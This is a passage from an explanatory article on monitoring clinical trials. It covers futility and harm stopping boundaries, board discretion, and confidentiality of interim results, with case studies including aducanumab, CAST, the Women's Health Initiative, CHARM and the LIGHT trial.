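Beta is the false negative rate, the chance of missing a benefit of the planned size, and equals 1 minus the power. A beta-spending function spreads beta over the trial by setting how much of it can be used by each look, as an alpha-spending function does with the false positive rate. At each look, the statistician sets a lower boundary so that, if the treatment has the planned benefit, the total chance of having stopped for futility by then equals that amount.

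One common family of functions is:

β(t) = β × (1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

The planners choose γ, and a higher value releases more of the rate early. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues give the boundaries for a trial with 85% power, four equally spaced looks and an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary for benefit. The last row compares the trial's maximum size with the 1,000 patients it would need if nobody looked early.

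| | γ = −4 | γ = −2 | γ = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beta released by halfway | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| Stop at 25% of data if z is below | −1.06 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| Stop at 50% | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| Stop at 75% | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Largest possible trial | about 1,040 | about 1,090 | about 1,390 |

A futility rule always reduces power somewhat, because it can turn an eventual success into a failure but never the reverse. Planners can make up the loss by enrolling more patients. With γ at +2, the trial could grow by more than a third, which defeats much of the rule's purpose unless the planners expect most of their treatments to fail. ACTIV-1, a trial of drugs that calm the immune system in Covid-19 patients, set γ at −2. The cautious setting of −4 stops a trial at the halfway point only if the treatment is doing no better than the control, which is almost exactly the threshold under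 the strict version of reverse conditional power.

Some treatments take months to show a benefit, and a strict futility rule could end the trial before that happens. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) adds that a formal futility analysis may be of little use in such trials. Unless the analysis comes very early, the sponsor will already have recruited most of the patients and spent most of the money.

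### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule also lowers the false positive rate, because it stops a few trials of ineffective treatments that would otherwise have reached significance by chance. Planners can keep the lower rate or relax the threshold for declaring success.

If a trial has one halfway look, uses the current-trend rule from the first table and keeps the final threshold at 1.96, the false positive rate is about 2.1% when the board always follows the rule. If the board ignores the rule, the rate is 2.5%, which the regulator already allowed, so the rule is non-binding.

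A binding rule lowers the final threshold to about 1.86, which brings the false positive rate back up to 2.5% if the board follows the rule. If the board lets a trial continue after it has crossed the futility boundary, the rate rises to about 3.1%. In return, the sponsor regains only about one percentage point of power.

*Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) describes how to set the boundaries for a non-binding design. The planners first calculate the boundaries for benefit as if there were no futility rule. They then solve for the futility boundaries and the size of the trial together, so that the trial reaches its target power even if the board stops whenever the futility rule allows.

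The E20 draft published by FDA favors non-binding futility rules because they let boards respond to unexpected safety problems. Gallo and Roychoudhury give other reasons to override a rule: later patients may differ from earlier ones, or the treatment may be helping one important group. A board that overrides a rule can schedule another look at the data without committing to finish the trial. The MRC Biostatistics Unit, a British research group, told the drafters that they had not clearly explained when departures from a planned rule are acceptable. It also wanted sponsors to simulate the effects of such departures.

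The sponsor gains most from this flexibility. It can keep testing a promising drug after an unlucky start, and the regulator has little reason to object because the risk of a false positive has not increased. Participants may gain too if the drug works. If it doesn't, they endure extra months of treatment and the sponsor pays for a longer trial.

A non-binding futility rule is a weak commitment. A company whose future depends on one drug can keep testing it after the results meet the agreed criterion for stopping, without any statistical penalty. The E20 draft limits this a little by asking sponsors to list beforehand the factors that might justify departing from a rule. A sponsor could go further and name the date of the next interim analysis and the result that would end the trial at that point. This would leave room for judgement without letting the sponsor postpone the decision indefinitely.

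### The aducanumab trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, had good reason to plan for failure. Trials of 244 compounds for the disease had failed between 2002 and 2014, according to a case study from the University of Washington (2022).

In 2015 Biogen started two identical trials, ENGAGE in August and EMERGE in September. Together they enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's in 20 countries. Participants received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on a scale that scores memory, judgement and everyday functioning from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning more impairment.

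Biogen planned one futility analysis, to be done when about half the participants had been enrolled long enough to complete the 78 weeks. Outside statisticians would calculate the conditional power for each dose in each trial, assuming that the effect in the remaining patients would match an estimate from both trials combined. The trials would count as futile if the conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials.

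The analysis used data up to 26 December 2018. By then, people on the high dose had declined 18% less than people on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. Conditional power for the high dose was 12% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. The monitoring board recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019.

More results had come in since December. Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen announces regulatory filing plan for Aducanumab* (2019) reports that the number of people who had completed the 18 months rose from 1,748 to 2,066. In the larger dataset, EMERGE met its endpoint. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, scores worsened by 1.74 points on the placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, a difference of 22% (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, the high-dose group still did 2% worse than the placebo group.

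On 22 October 2019, Biogen (2019) announced that it would apply for approval after all. It said the new result came mainly from patients' greater exposure to the high dose in the larger dataset. According to Gallo and Roychoudhury, the FDA had told the company in June that it would have been better not to declare the trials futile.

FDA staff disagreed about the evidence. In a briefing document for outside advisers, the agency argued that ENGAGE did not cancel out EMERGE, but its statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab*. In November 2020 the advisers voted 10 to 0, with one undecided, against treating EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. They also accused the FDA of presenting the analyses in a biased way, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

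The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*), which can rest on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid. Biogen then had to confirm the benefit in another trial, ENVISION, planned for 1,512 patients. It ended that trial early (*Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*) and withdrew the drug from sale in 2024, and nobody has established whether aducanumab slows the disease.

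### Which part failed

The 20% threshold was reasonable if the drug worked equally well in both trials. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that combining the trials halves the risk of wrongly reaching the threshold at the halfway point, from 9.2% to 4.6% for each trial. But if the drug works as planned in one trial and not at all in the other, the risk for the trial where it works rises to 17%.

The interim results looked much more like that second situation. An 18% benefit and a 15% harm nearly cancel out, so the statisticians were in effect assuming that the drug would barely help the remaining EMERGE patients. At the FDA's request, they later recalculated the conditional power from each trial's own results. It was still 0% for ENGAGE but 59% for EMERGE, so the trials would not have met the futility criterion. Under the design assumption, EMERGE's conditional power would have been about 85%.

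The drug could still have had the same effect in both trials. Their final results differed by 0.42 points, about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. Averaging the trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.10. If that is the true benefit, chance inflated the result in EMERGE, and 12% may not have been a bad forecast. The significant result in EMERGE therefore doesn't prove that stopping was wrong.

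The plan's weakness was that it didn't specify what to do if the trials had conflicting results. Because the rule was non-binding, the board could have recommended continuing until a later look. Gallo and Roychoudhury think the conflicting results might have justified this, but say they can't judge definitively because they don't know everything the board considered.

The timing made the decision harder. In March 2017 Biogen had raised the target dose for the roughly two-thirds of participants who carried a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's. Those who had completed 78 weeks by December 2018 had enrolled before most of the others, so the interim data under-represented the new dose. Stopping also saved only about ten months, because recruitment had ended in July 2018 and the last participants would have finished around January 2020. But about 35% of people on the high dose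 developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms, and continuing would have exposed participants to more of that risk.

The extra data explain only a small part of the reversal. Between December and March, the estimated benefit in EMERGE rose from 18% to 22%. Analysing the trials separately made a much bigger difference, raising the conditional power from 12% to 59% without adding any patients.

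Biogen attributed the split to dosing after the results were known. EMERGE enrolled more people after the dose change, but the share of high-dose patients who received every possible full dose was 29% in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. That gap seems too small to turn a 22% benefit into a 2% harm. The low dose in ENGAGE also did better than the high dose, which is hard to explain if patients simply needed more of the drug. The advisers objected that EMERGE was as likely to be the anomaly as ENGAGE, according to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*.

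The assumption of a shared effect probably did the most damage before the trials stopped, and the selective reading of their results did the most afterwards. The board was allowed to depart from the plan but didn't. After the stop, Biogen and the FDA had not agreed in advance how to weigh one positive trial against one negative one, and Biogen had a strong interest in the answer.

Some Alzheimer's researchers concluded that futility analyses are too risky for their field, and one called them a "statistical misadventure". Gallo and Roychoudhury reply that rejecting them altogether would mean continuing a trial no matter how bad its results were. They instead propose setting cautious thresholds and examining any conflict in the data before stopping.

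### How often trials stop, and what they save

Few trial protocols include a formal futility rule. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 894 trial protocols, of which 38 (4%) planned an interim analysis for futility and 21 gave an explicit statistical rule for it. Of the trials reviewed, 46 stopped early for benefit or futility, 37 of them without relying on a formal interim analysis or stopping rule.

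Walter and colleagues also examined 52 published trials that had stopped for futility, typically with about half their planned data. Thirty of the reports gave no stopping criterion set in advance. The team could calculate conditional power for 25 trials that had not reported it. If the current trend continued, conditional power was below 15% in 23 of the 25, so stopping looked sensible. Under the effect size assumed in the trial's design, it was below 15% in only eight and above 50% in six. The survey cannot establish which of those six would have succeeded, but many reports leave out the assumption on which the decision to stop depends.

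Stopping for futility also biases the estimate, in the opposite direction from stopping for benefit. Trials that stop for futility tend to have interim results that are poor partly by chance, so on average they underestimate the treatment's effect. This could discourage researchers from testing the treatment again.

The possible savings are moderate. In *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014) simulated a single futility look in 33 finished British trials, using the design assumption. A look after 75% of planned recruitment, with a threshold of 30%, would have stopped ten unsuccessful trials and no successful ones. Those trials would have enrolled 807 fewer patients, about 4% of everyone enrolled across the 33 trials. A look at the halfway point would have stopped none of the trials.

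Judging futility by the current trend can save more time and money, but with a higher risk of stopping a trial that would have found a benefit. *Stopping clinical trials early for futility* looked back at nine trials, five of which had found no benefit. Four of those five could have stopped halfway through. Three of the four would have finished between 4 and 40 months sooner and saved between £44,000 and £385,000 each, while the fourth had already finished recruiting. But the same method could also have stopped all four trials that found worthwhile benefits, after a quarter of their patients had enrolled.

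Sully and colleagues assumed that each patient's result was available as soon as the patient joined, which overstates the savings. When the endpoint takes 18 months to measure, as in the aducanumab trials, a sponsor may have enrolled everyone before half the results are in.

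## Stopping for harm, and when a board departs from its rules

A treatment that is doing worse than the control may not work, or it may be injuring people. Futility rules do not distinguish between these possibilities, so boards also use a boundary for harm. They usually require less evidence to conclude that a treatment is harmful than to conclude that it is beneficial.

### Why harm needs less proof

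Doctors may give a useless drug to thousands of people if a board stops a trial for a benefit that isn't real. If it stops for a harm that isn't real, the participants return to ordinary treatment, but future patients may lose a drug that would have helped them. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) warn that a mistaken stop can permanently ruin a promising drug's reputation. Even so, they and the FDA think a board should usually need less proof of harm than of benefit. A loose harm boundary also cannot produce false claims of success, because it can only end trials.

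The planners of two heart failure trials wrote this difference into their rules. MERIT-HF tested metoprolol, a type of drug that doctors had avoided in heart failure for fear of making it worse. CHARM tested candesartan, which relaxes the blood vessels. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure Assessment* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes CHARM's rules. The table gives the z-score thresholds for stopping or for reaching a verdict at the final analysis.

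| | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| MERIT-HF, first look | 3.5 | −2.6 |
| MERIT-HF, final analysis | 2.05 | −2.3 |
| CHARM, first 18 months | 3.89 | −3.29 |
| CHARM, later looks | 3.29 | −2.58 |

A harm boundary that mirrored the O'Brien-Fleming boundary would require a z-score of −4.56 at the first of five looks, which is far stricter than −2.6. If a trial has 90% power and the drug does as much harm as the trial's planners hoped it would do good, the trial has about a one in eight chance of crossing −2.6 at that look, with a fifth of the data in, and a one in a thousand chance of crossing −4.56. If the harm is twice as large, the chances are 62% and 5%. The looser boundary would rarely stop a trial wrongly at that look. It would stop about one in 200 trials of a drug with no effect, and one in 40,000 trials of a drug that works as planned.

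A harm boundary can still be too loose. Using −1.96 at each of five looks would stop about 7% of trials for harm when the drug has no effect. In ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, mortality was at one point about two standard errors higher on the drug than on placebo. The board let the trial continue, and the final results from 16,000 patients showed that atenolol reduced deaths by 15%. DeMets and colleagues regard such a complete reversal as uncommon, but say that bad early trends often fade.

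Boards sometimes want stronger evidence of harm than usual when doctors already prescribe a drug widely. A disappointing result may not change doctors' habits, so the board may need to establish whether the drug is dangerous. If few doctors use a treatment, showing that it doesn't help is enough to keep it out of practice. For example, CONSENSUS-II tested injections of enalapril soon after a heart attack, which was not routine care. Its board recommended stopping even though chance could explain the gap between the six-month death rates, 11.0% on enalapril and 10.2% on placebo (p = 0.26).

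More evidence may also be worth having when a drug has other benefits. Milrinone improves heart function and the ability to exercise, and some patients might accept a higher risk of death for a better daily life. The board of the PROMISE trial therefore let it continue after a survival benefit looked unlikely. By the end, 168 of 561 patients on milrinone and 127 of 527 on placebo had died (p = 0.038). Doctors got an answer they could rely on, but some participants probably died because the trial continued.

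### Harms without a boundary

Planners can set boundaries only for the harms they suspect. For some unexpected harms, a single case may be enough to implicate the drug; the FDA gives the example of agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Others, such as heart attacks in older people, also occur without the drug, so only a comparison between the groups can reveal an excess.

Giving every possible side effect its own boundary would not work. If a board checks 100 side effects of a harmless drug against a threshold of 1.96, it should expect two or three false alarms at a single look. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 2.5% would require a z-score of about 3.5 for each side effect. But a drug that doubles the rate of a rare side effect, from 10 cases to 20 in groups of equal size, produces a z-score of only about 1.8. So the board has to consider how serious the problem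 is, whether the drug could plausibly cause it and whether related problems are increasing.

The board also has to weigh the harm against any benefit. But according to Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*, many boards receive data on benefit only if they ask, and asking alerts the sponsor to a safety concern. Cytel sells statistical services to drug companies, but its proposal to include the benefit data in every report is sensible and easy to carry out.

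A board that sees harm in one group of patients can stop the trial for that group alone. In a trial of ketanserin, a drug for people with poor circulation in the legs, among patients who were also taking certain diuretics, 35 died on the drug and 15 on placebo. The other patients showed no such trend. The board ended the trial only for patients on those diuretics. DeMets and colleagues call this a difficult decision and would rarely recommend it, since a search through enough subgroups will turn up one that is doing badly by chance.

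### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors gave them encainide or flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, and assumed this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested these two drugs and a third, moricizine, against placebo. Enrollment began in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients.

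The investigators had designed a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the board met before enrolment began, tightened the standard for benefit and added a matching boundary for harm, which nobody expected to need. The board called the harm boundary advisory so that it could act before the results crossed it.

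The board also chose to review the groups under coded labels to stay objective, though it could break the code at any time. In September 1988 it saw that 3 of 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 of 571 on "Drug Y" had died suddenly. If the treatments were equivalent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 trials. But these 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the planners expected, and the trial was meant to study long-term use. The board did not break the code and planned to meet again in six months.

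Drug Y was the active treatment. The difference would have crossed the harm boundary, but the count was incomplete. Once the hospitals had reported all the deaths up to that date, there were 10 on placebo and 22 on the drugs, a difference that would not have crossed the boundary (p is about 0.05). If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have had to explain why its evidence later weakened.

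The trial's coordinating centre kept producing monthly summaries, and in January 1989 it told the sponsor, NIH's heart institute, that the gap had widened. The board learned which group was which in a conference call on 2 March, and asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths. By its mid-April meeting, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 on the matching placebos. Deaths from all causes stood at 56 and 22. The board recommended dropping both drugs, and the sponsor learned of the recommendation the same day. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died or suffered a cardiac arrest.

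The code probably slowed the board. A board that accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit cannot apply that standard without knowing which group received the drug. If the board had broken the code in September, it still would not have been justified in stopping at once, because reports were missing, but it could have asked for those reports and met again sooner.

Moricizine continued in a second trial, CAST-II, because few patients had taken it and its early results were slightly favourable. The first trial had given everyone an active drug for a short period before randomisation, so nobody could tell whether starting treatment was dangerous. CAST-II added a placebo group for the first two weeks. In April 1991 the board saw that 12 patients in one group and 3 in the other had died during those two weeks. This time it unblinded the data immediately, found that the 12 had been on moricizine,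 and arranged to meet in three months instead of six. By July the deaths stood at 15 to 3 and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, so the board recommended stopping.

### The Women's Health Initiative

Deaths were the obvious outcome to count in CAST. The hormone trials of the Women's Health Initiative were harder to monitor than CAST because hormones might prevent some diseases and cause others. The larger trial gave oestrogen plus progestin to 8,506 women past menopause and a placebo to 8,102. It mainly tested whether hormones prevent heart disease, and the main feared harm was breast cancer.

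The philosopher Roger Stanev (2015) describes the stopping rule in *Data and Safety Monitoring Board and the Ratio Decidendi of the Trial*. The board would consider stopping for harm only if one of the monitored diseases crossed its harm boundary and a global index also suggested that the hormones were doing more harm than good overall. The index combined heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, blood clots in the lungs, cancers of the womb lining and bowel, hip fractures and deaths from other causes. Before settling on the rule, the statisticians showed board members imaginary interim results and asked how they would respond.

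On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the board recommended stopping because breast cancer had crossed its stopping boundary and the index also pointed to harm. The trial had been due to run for 8.5 years, according to NEJM Clinician. Compared with placebo, every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year had 8 more breast cancers, 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more clots in the lungs, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

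Without the index, a rise in breast cancer could have ended the trial even if the hormones were preventing more disease than they caused. But any index has to weight different events, and this one counted the first listed event each woman had, so a hip fracture counted as much as a death. Later evidence only partly supports the breast cancer warning. Cancerworld's *20-year WHI follow-up study finds oestrogen selectively protects against breast cancer* reports that women assigned to the combined hormones had more breast cancer but were no more likely to die of it.

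The rule helped less in the second trial, which gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. Oestrogen was raising the risk of stroke without reducing heart disease, but the results had not crossed any harm boundary. The board voted 5 to 4 to continue. Members also rated their conviction from 0 (definitely stop) to 100 (definitely continue), and their answers ranged from 45 to 55. The heart institute convened a second panel, and NIH ended the trial in February 2004. The 20-year follow-up found fewer breast cancers and fewer deaths from breast cancer among women who had taken oestrogen alone, so the balance of benefit and harm was even less clear than it had seemed.

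### How much discretion a board should have

The oestrogen-alone trial illustrates why boards want to treat boundaries as guidelines. Its rule required a boundary to be crossed before stopping, but a steady increase in strokes with no benefit to the heart might be a good reason to stop without a crossing. A rule that covered every combination of eight outcomes would be too complicated to agree on.

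Evidence from outside a trial can also change what its results mean. CARET tested beta-carotene and vitamin A supplements in smokers and people who had worked with asbestos. Its board saw 28% more lung cancer among people taking the supplements (p = 0.02), which did not meet the trial's stopping criteria. But a Finnish trial had recently found 474 lung cancers among men taking beta-carotene and 402 among a similar number who were not. The two results together were much more convincing than either alone, and CARET stopped 21 months early. Incomplete data are another reason for discretion, since CAST's first alarming result shrank when the missing reports came in.

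The argument for keeping to the rules is that people who have seen the results can always find a reason to do what they already prefer. Ellenberg would therefore let boards depart from their criteria only when something unexpected changes the balance of benefit and risk. CARET probably meets this standard, because its planners could not have known what the Finnish trial would find. The oestrogen-alone decision is more doubtful, because the planners knew from the start that hormones might raise the risk of some diseases and lower the risk of others. The institute that convened the second panel also had a history of pressing the board for particular recommendations.

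CHARM's board faced the opposite problem, a benefit that crossed its boundary. The programme consisted of three linked trials with 7,599 patients in total, and its rule applied to deaths in all three combined. At the fourth interim analysis, in March 2001, 260 patients on candesartan and 339 on placebo had died. The p-value was 0.0006, below the limit of 0.001. The three members, who included the Stuart Pocock behind one of the standard boundaries, voted unanimously to continue. They gave five reasons in their later account:

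- The difference in deaths was statistically significant in only one of the three trials.
- Many reported hospital admissions and deaths were still awaiting review by the endpoint committee.
- Most patients had been in the trial for a fairly short time, and candesartan is a long-term treatment.
- No earlier trial had shown that the drug saved lives in heart failure, and a small one had hinted at the reverse.
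- Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit.

The estimated reduction in the death rate then fell from 24% when the board voted to 9% at the end, when 886 patients had died on candesartan and 945 on placebo (p = 0.055). The drug did clearly reduce the trials' main endpoint, death from heart or circulatory disease or admission to hospital for heart failure. If the programme had stopped in 2001, doctors would have greatly overestimated how many lives candesartan saves.

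Most of the board's reasons were weak by Ellenberg's standard. The members knew before the trial that early stops exaggerate benefits, that earlier evidence was thin and that follow-up would still be short in 2001, so they could have asked then for a stricter boundary or a minimum period of follow-up. Only the backlog of unreviewed events and the uneven results across the three trials were new, and neither was very surprising.

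The board's best defence is its charter, which required both a crossed boundary and proof beyond reasonable doubt, likely to change medical practice, for stopping the trial. The members were therefore within their rules, but the wording was vague enough to justify either decision. The good outcome doesn't prove that they chose correctly either. The account comes from the board members and their analyst, and a board whose decision had led to unnecessary deaths might have been slower to publish one.

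### Stanev's case for public precedents

Boards seldom explain decisions like these. Stanev quotes the statistician Janet Wittes, who recalled that hours of argument about continuing a trial could end up as one sentence in the minutes. He proposes that boards work more like appeal courts, basing each decision on a stated general principle, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*. They would also publish their decisions so that later boards could follow them or explain why they didn't.

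Courts can depart from a rule without abandoning rules, because they have to say what the rule was for. Canadian law used to bar people from testifying against their spouses, to protect marriages. In 1991 the Supreme Court made an exception for couples who had separated with no hope of reconciliation, since there was no longer a marriage to protect. CHARM's board could similarly have said that a trial of a lifelong treatment should not stop for an early survival gain until patients have been followed for two years. The next board could then have put that principle in its charter, where it would bind people who had not yet seen any results.

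Precedents would not remove disagreement. The Women's Health Initiative board tried to apply the same principles to the oestrogen-alone trial as to the combined one, and still split almost evenly. No higher body can overrule a bad decision either, although Stanev thinks publicity would still be useful. His Coronary Drug Project example is weaker. He says the project's board broke its stopping rule by continuing after one drug, clofibrate, had crossed a boundary for benefit. But that boundary was the ordinary 5% significance level, which results cross by chance far too often when they are checked repeatedly, and clofibrate did not clearly reduce deaths in the end.

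The main objection to the proposal is that it would breach confidentiality. If CHARM's board had published its reasons in March 2001, everyone would have learned that patients on candesartan were dying less often, and doctors might have abandoned the trial before the difference shrank. Stanev considers this worry paternalistic because it assumes that doctors and the public would overreact to early results. The assumption seems fair, since even experts find it hard to ignore a large early difference. Stanev accepts that keeping the discussions private by default may be justified if boards keep proper records and give the public a rationale.

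Publishing after the trial ends would avoid most of the problem. The CHARM and Women's Health Initiative boards both did this, and *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) collects 29 such accounts, many of them about heart disease. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman conclude that no rule can replace a board's judgement, which is almost the opposite of Stanev's conclusion. But they chose the trials and invited people who had worked on them to write the accounts, so the collection may leave out the decisions that boards would least like to defend. If boards had to publish every decision, those would be included too. The precedents would be published years late, and members who fear lawsuits might write cautiously, but later boards would have more to learn from than a one-sentence minute.

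## Keeping interim results from investigators and sponsors

While a trial is running, almost nobody outside the board should know how the treatment groups compare. The board can explain its decisions once the trial is over. People often confuse this interim confidentiality with treatment blinding, but a trial can have either one without the other. Blinding hides from patients and doctors who is receiving which treatment.

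### Blinding and confidentiality

In the 1990s, four trials compared keyhole surgery with open surgery for colon cancer. Surgeons know which operation they have performed, so these trials were open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew the treatment. The organisers could still keep the overall comparison confidential, as the FDA expects of open-label trials in general. Doctors see what happens to their own patients, but only the board and its statistician see the combined results from every hospital.

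One hospital's results reveal very little about which treatment is better. Suppose 2,000 patients join an open-label trial at 100 hospitals, and 20% die on the old treatment and 15% on the new one. The combined results would favour the new treatment by nearly three standard errors. But each hospital would have only about ten patients in each group, so only half of the hospitals would see fewer deaths on the new treatment, and more than a quarter would see more. The sponsor's data staff are a bigger risk, because anyone with the full database and the list of who received which treatment can count the deaths in each group.

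Interim results can leak from a double-blind trial even if every participant stays blinded. If a newspaper reports that the new drug is preventing heart attacks, a participant who still doesn't know whether she is taking it may leave the trial to make sure she gets it.

The table shows who normally knows what while a trial is running.

| | Individual treatments, double-blind trial | Individual treatments, open-label trial | Results for all groups combined | Comparison between groups |
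|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | No | Own | No | No |
| Investigator | No | Own patients' | Some | No |
| Sponsor | No | Often | Yes | No |
| Steering committee | No | Often | Yes | No |
| Independent statistician | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board | Yes, or by code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2012 Ellenberg wrote that most US government sponsors had not adopted the usual ban on showing unblinded results to the sponsor's representatives.

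Figures that combine the treatment and control groups are fairly safe to share because they are hard to interpret. In CRASH-2, the trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding, the drug cut the death rate by only about a tenth. The combined death rate was 15.3%, and the planners had expected 20% of the control group to die. Anyone who trusted that forecast, which was too high, would have concluded that the drug was nearly halving the death rate.

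### How leaked results damage a trial

Recruitment is usually the first thing to suffer when investigators see interim results. A Toronto trial of radiotherapy before surgery for rectal cancer routinely showed its investigators the interim results. These suggested no benefit, the doctors lost interest, and the trial ended after 125 patients. Fleming, Sharples and colleagues (2008), in *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility*, quote the organisers as saying the trial died "a natural death". The Toronto team still claimed a benefit for one subgroup. Researchers had to run another trial to get a reliable answer, and it showed no benefit for the subgroup or for patients in general.

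Participants may also drop out or switch treatments. In a trial of sorafenib for kidney cancer, early data showed that the drug delayed tumour growth, and the organisers then allowed patients on placebo to switch to it. In the final analysis the death rate was 12% lower in the sorafenib group (p = 0.146), although many patients in the placebo group had also taken the drug. Switching may well have been good for them, but it meant researchers could no longer tell whether sorafenib helps people live longer.

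A leak can also bias how doctors assess outcomes. A doctor who has heard that the drug prevents heart attacks may be slower to diagnose one in a patient who seems to be taking it. Blinding protects against this only if the doctor can't guess the treatment, and side effects often make guessing easy. Doctors may also give some patients extra treatments, or try less hard to trace those who have moved away.

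A sponsor that sees interim results can redesign the trial to suit them. Suppose a trial of a useless drug has two unrelated endpoints, and halfway through, the sponsor checks which one looks better and makes it the main endpoint. The false positive rate rises from 2.5% to about 4.5%, although the final analysis looks ordinary. Even a change made for honest reasons would look suspect if the sponsor had seen the results.

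Premature publicity can mislead people outside the trial as well. The VALUE trial compared two blood pressure drugs, valsartan and amlodipine, in more than 15,000 patients. Early on, 178 patients had died on valsartan and 141 on amlodipine, a gap of about two standard errors. By the end, the deaths were 841 and 818. Valsartan patients still had more heart attacks, but they developed diabetes less often, an outcome the early data did not cover. Publishing the early results would probably have turned many doctors against valsartan.

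In the ADAPT trial, interim results caused problems even though they went no further than the steering committee. The trial tested whether naproxen and celecoxib, two anti-inflammatory painkillers, could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In December 2004, another study found that celecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. ADAPT's steering committee then looked at the trial's interim data, stopped the trial and announced concerns about both drugs. The excess of heart problems on naproxen was well within the range of chance, but the public reacted strongly against the drug. According to Fleming and colleagues, the monitoring board had disagreed with the decision, though their source is a personal communication.

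The colon cancer trials are a harder case, because the early results were complete and correct. Three of the four trials published short-term findings, such as pain and time in hospital, before they knew whether keyhole surgery affected the chance of the cancer returning. The first team warned surgeons not to offer the operation outside trials until that was known. The other two were much more optimistic, and many more surgeons began to use keyhole surgery outside trials. Fleming and colleagues object that a small rise in cancer deaths would easily outweigh a slightly quicker recovery. They served on the board of the fourth trial, so they had a stake in the argument, but their point is sound, because reliable short-term results can still leave out what patients most need to know.

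### Comparing cancer trials with and without confidentiality

People who already believed in confidentiality chose most of these examples. A fairer test would compare trials that kept interim results confidential with trials that did not, selecting them regardless of whether anything went wrong.

*Policies for study monitoring and interim reporting of results* (Green, Fleming and O'Fallon, 1987) compared two organisations that ran cancer trials, looking at how well their trials recruited patients and how they reported their results. One organisation let only its monitoring committees see interim results, while the other had no such committees and did not restrict who saw them.

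The organisation without committees had more problems with both recruitment and early publication. Doctors who saw unconvincing early results became less willing to enrol patients, so recruitment took longer and some trials had to close before reaching their targets. Other trials published positive early findings that did not match their own final results or those of other large trials.

This is only moderate evidence. Nobody assigned the two policies at random, and the study compares only two organisations, so any other difference between them could explain the result, however many trials each one ran. They may have differed in their hospitals, funding and treatments. If one tested less promising drugs, for example, its doctors might have lost interest anyway. The study was also written by people who favoured monitoring committees.

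The reporting problems are a more convincing reason to keep interim results confidential than the effect on recruitment. An organisation that publishes results whenever they look good will publish some that are due to chance, for the same reason that repeated testing produces false positives. The effect on recruitment is harder to predict because it depends on how doctors behave. In principle, researchers could test it by showing interim results to a random half of the hospitals in a trial, but few boards would agree to that.

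### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial, which tested the obesity drug naltrexone-bupropion (Contrave), is the best-known recent case of leaked interim results. The drug had slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate in earlier studies, and two other obesity drugs had left the market because they harmed the heart. The FDA therefore asked the developer, Orexigen, for a large trial of the drug's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease.

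The trial had to exclude serious harm in two stages. Its main measure was the hazard ratio, which is the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. After about 87 events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 2.0, which would rule out a doubling of the risk. Orexigen could then sell the drug while the trial continued. After 378 events, the upper limit had to be below 1.4.

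This arrangement meant giving interim results to a company whose trial was still running. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues (2016) describe the safeguards in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*. A small team at Orexigen would receive the results and use them only to apply for approval. The company's business leaders, the academics in charge and everyone else working on the trial would not see them. The FDA also agreed to keep them confidential.

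The trial randomised 8,910 people at 266 American centres. In November 2013, after 94 events, the board gave the company the first results. Of those events, 59 were on placebo and 35 on the drug, a hazard ratio of 0.59. Doctors had feared that the drug might damage the heart, but these results suggested that it protected it.

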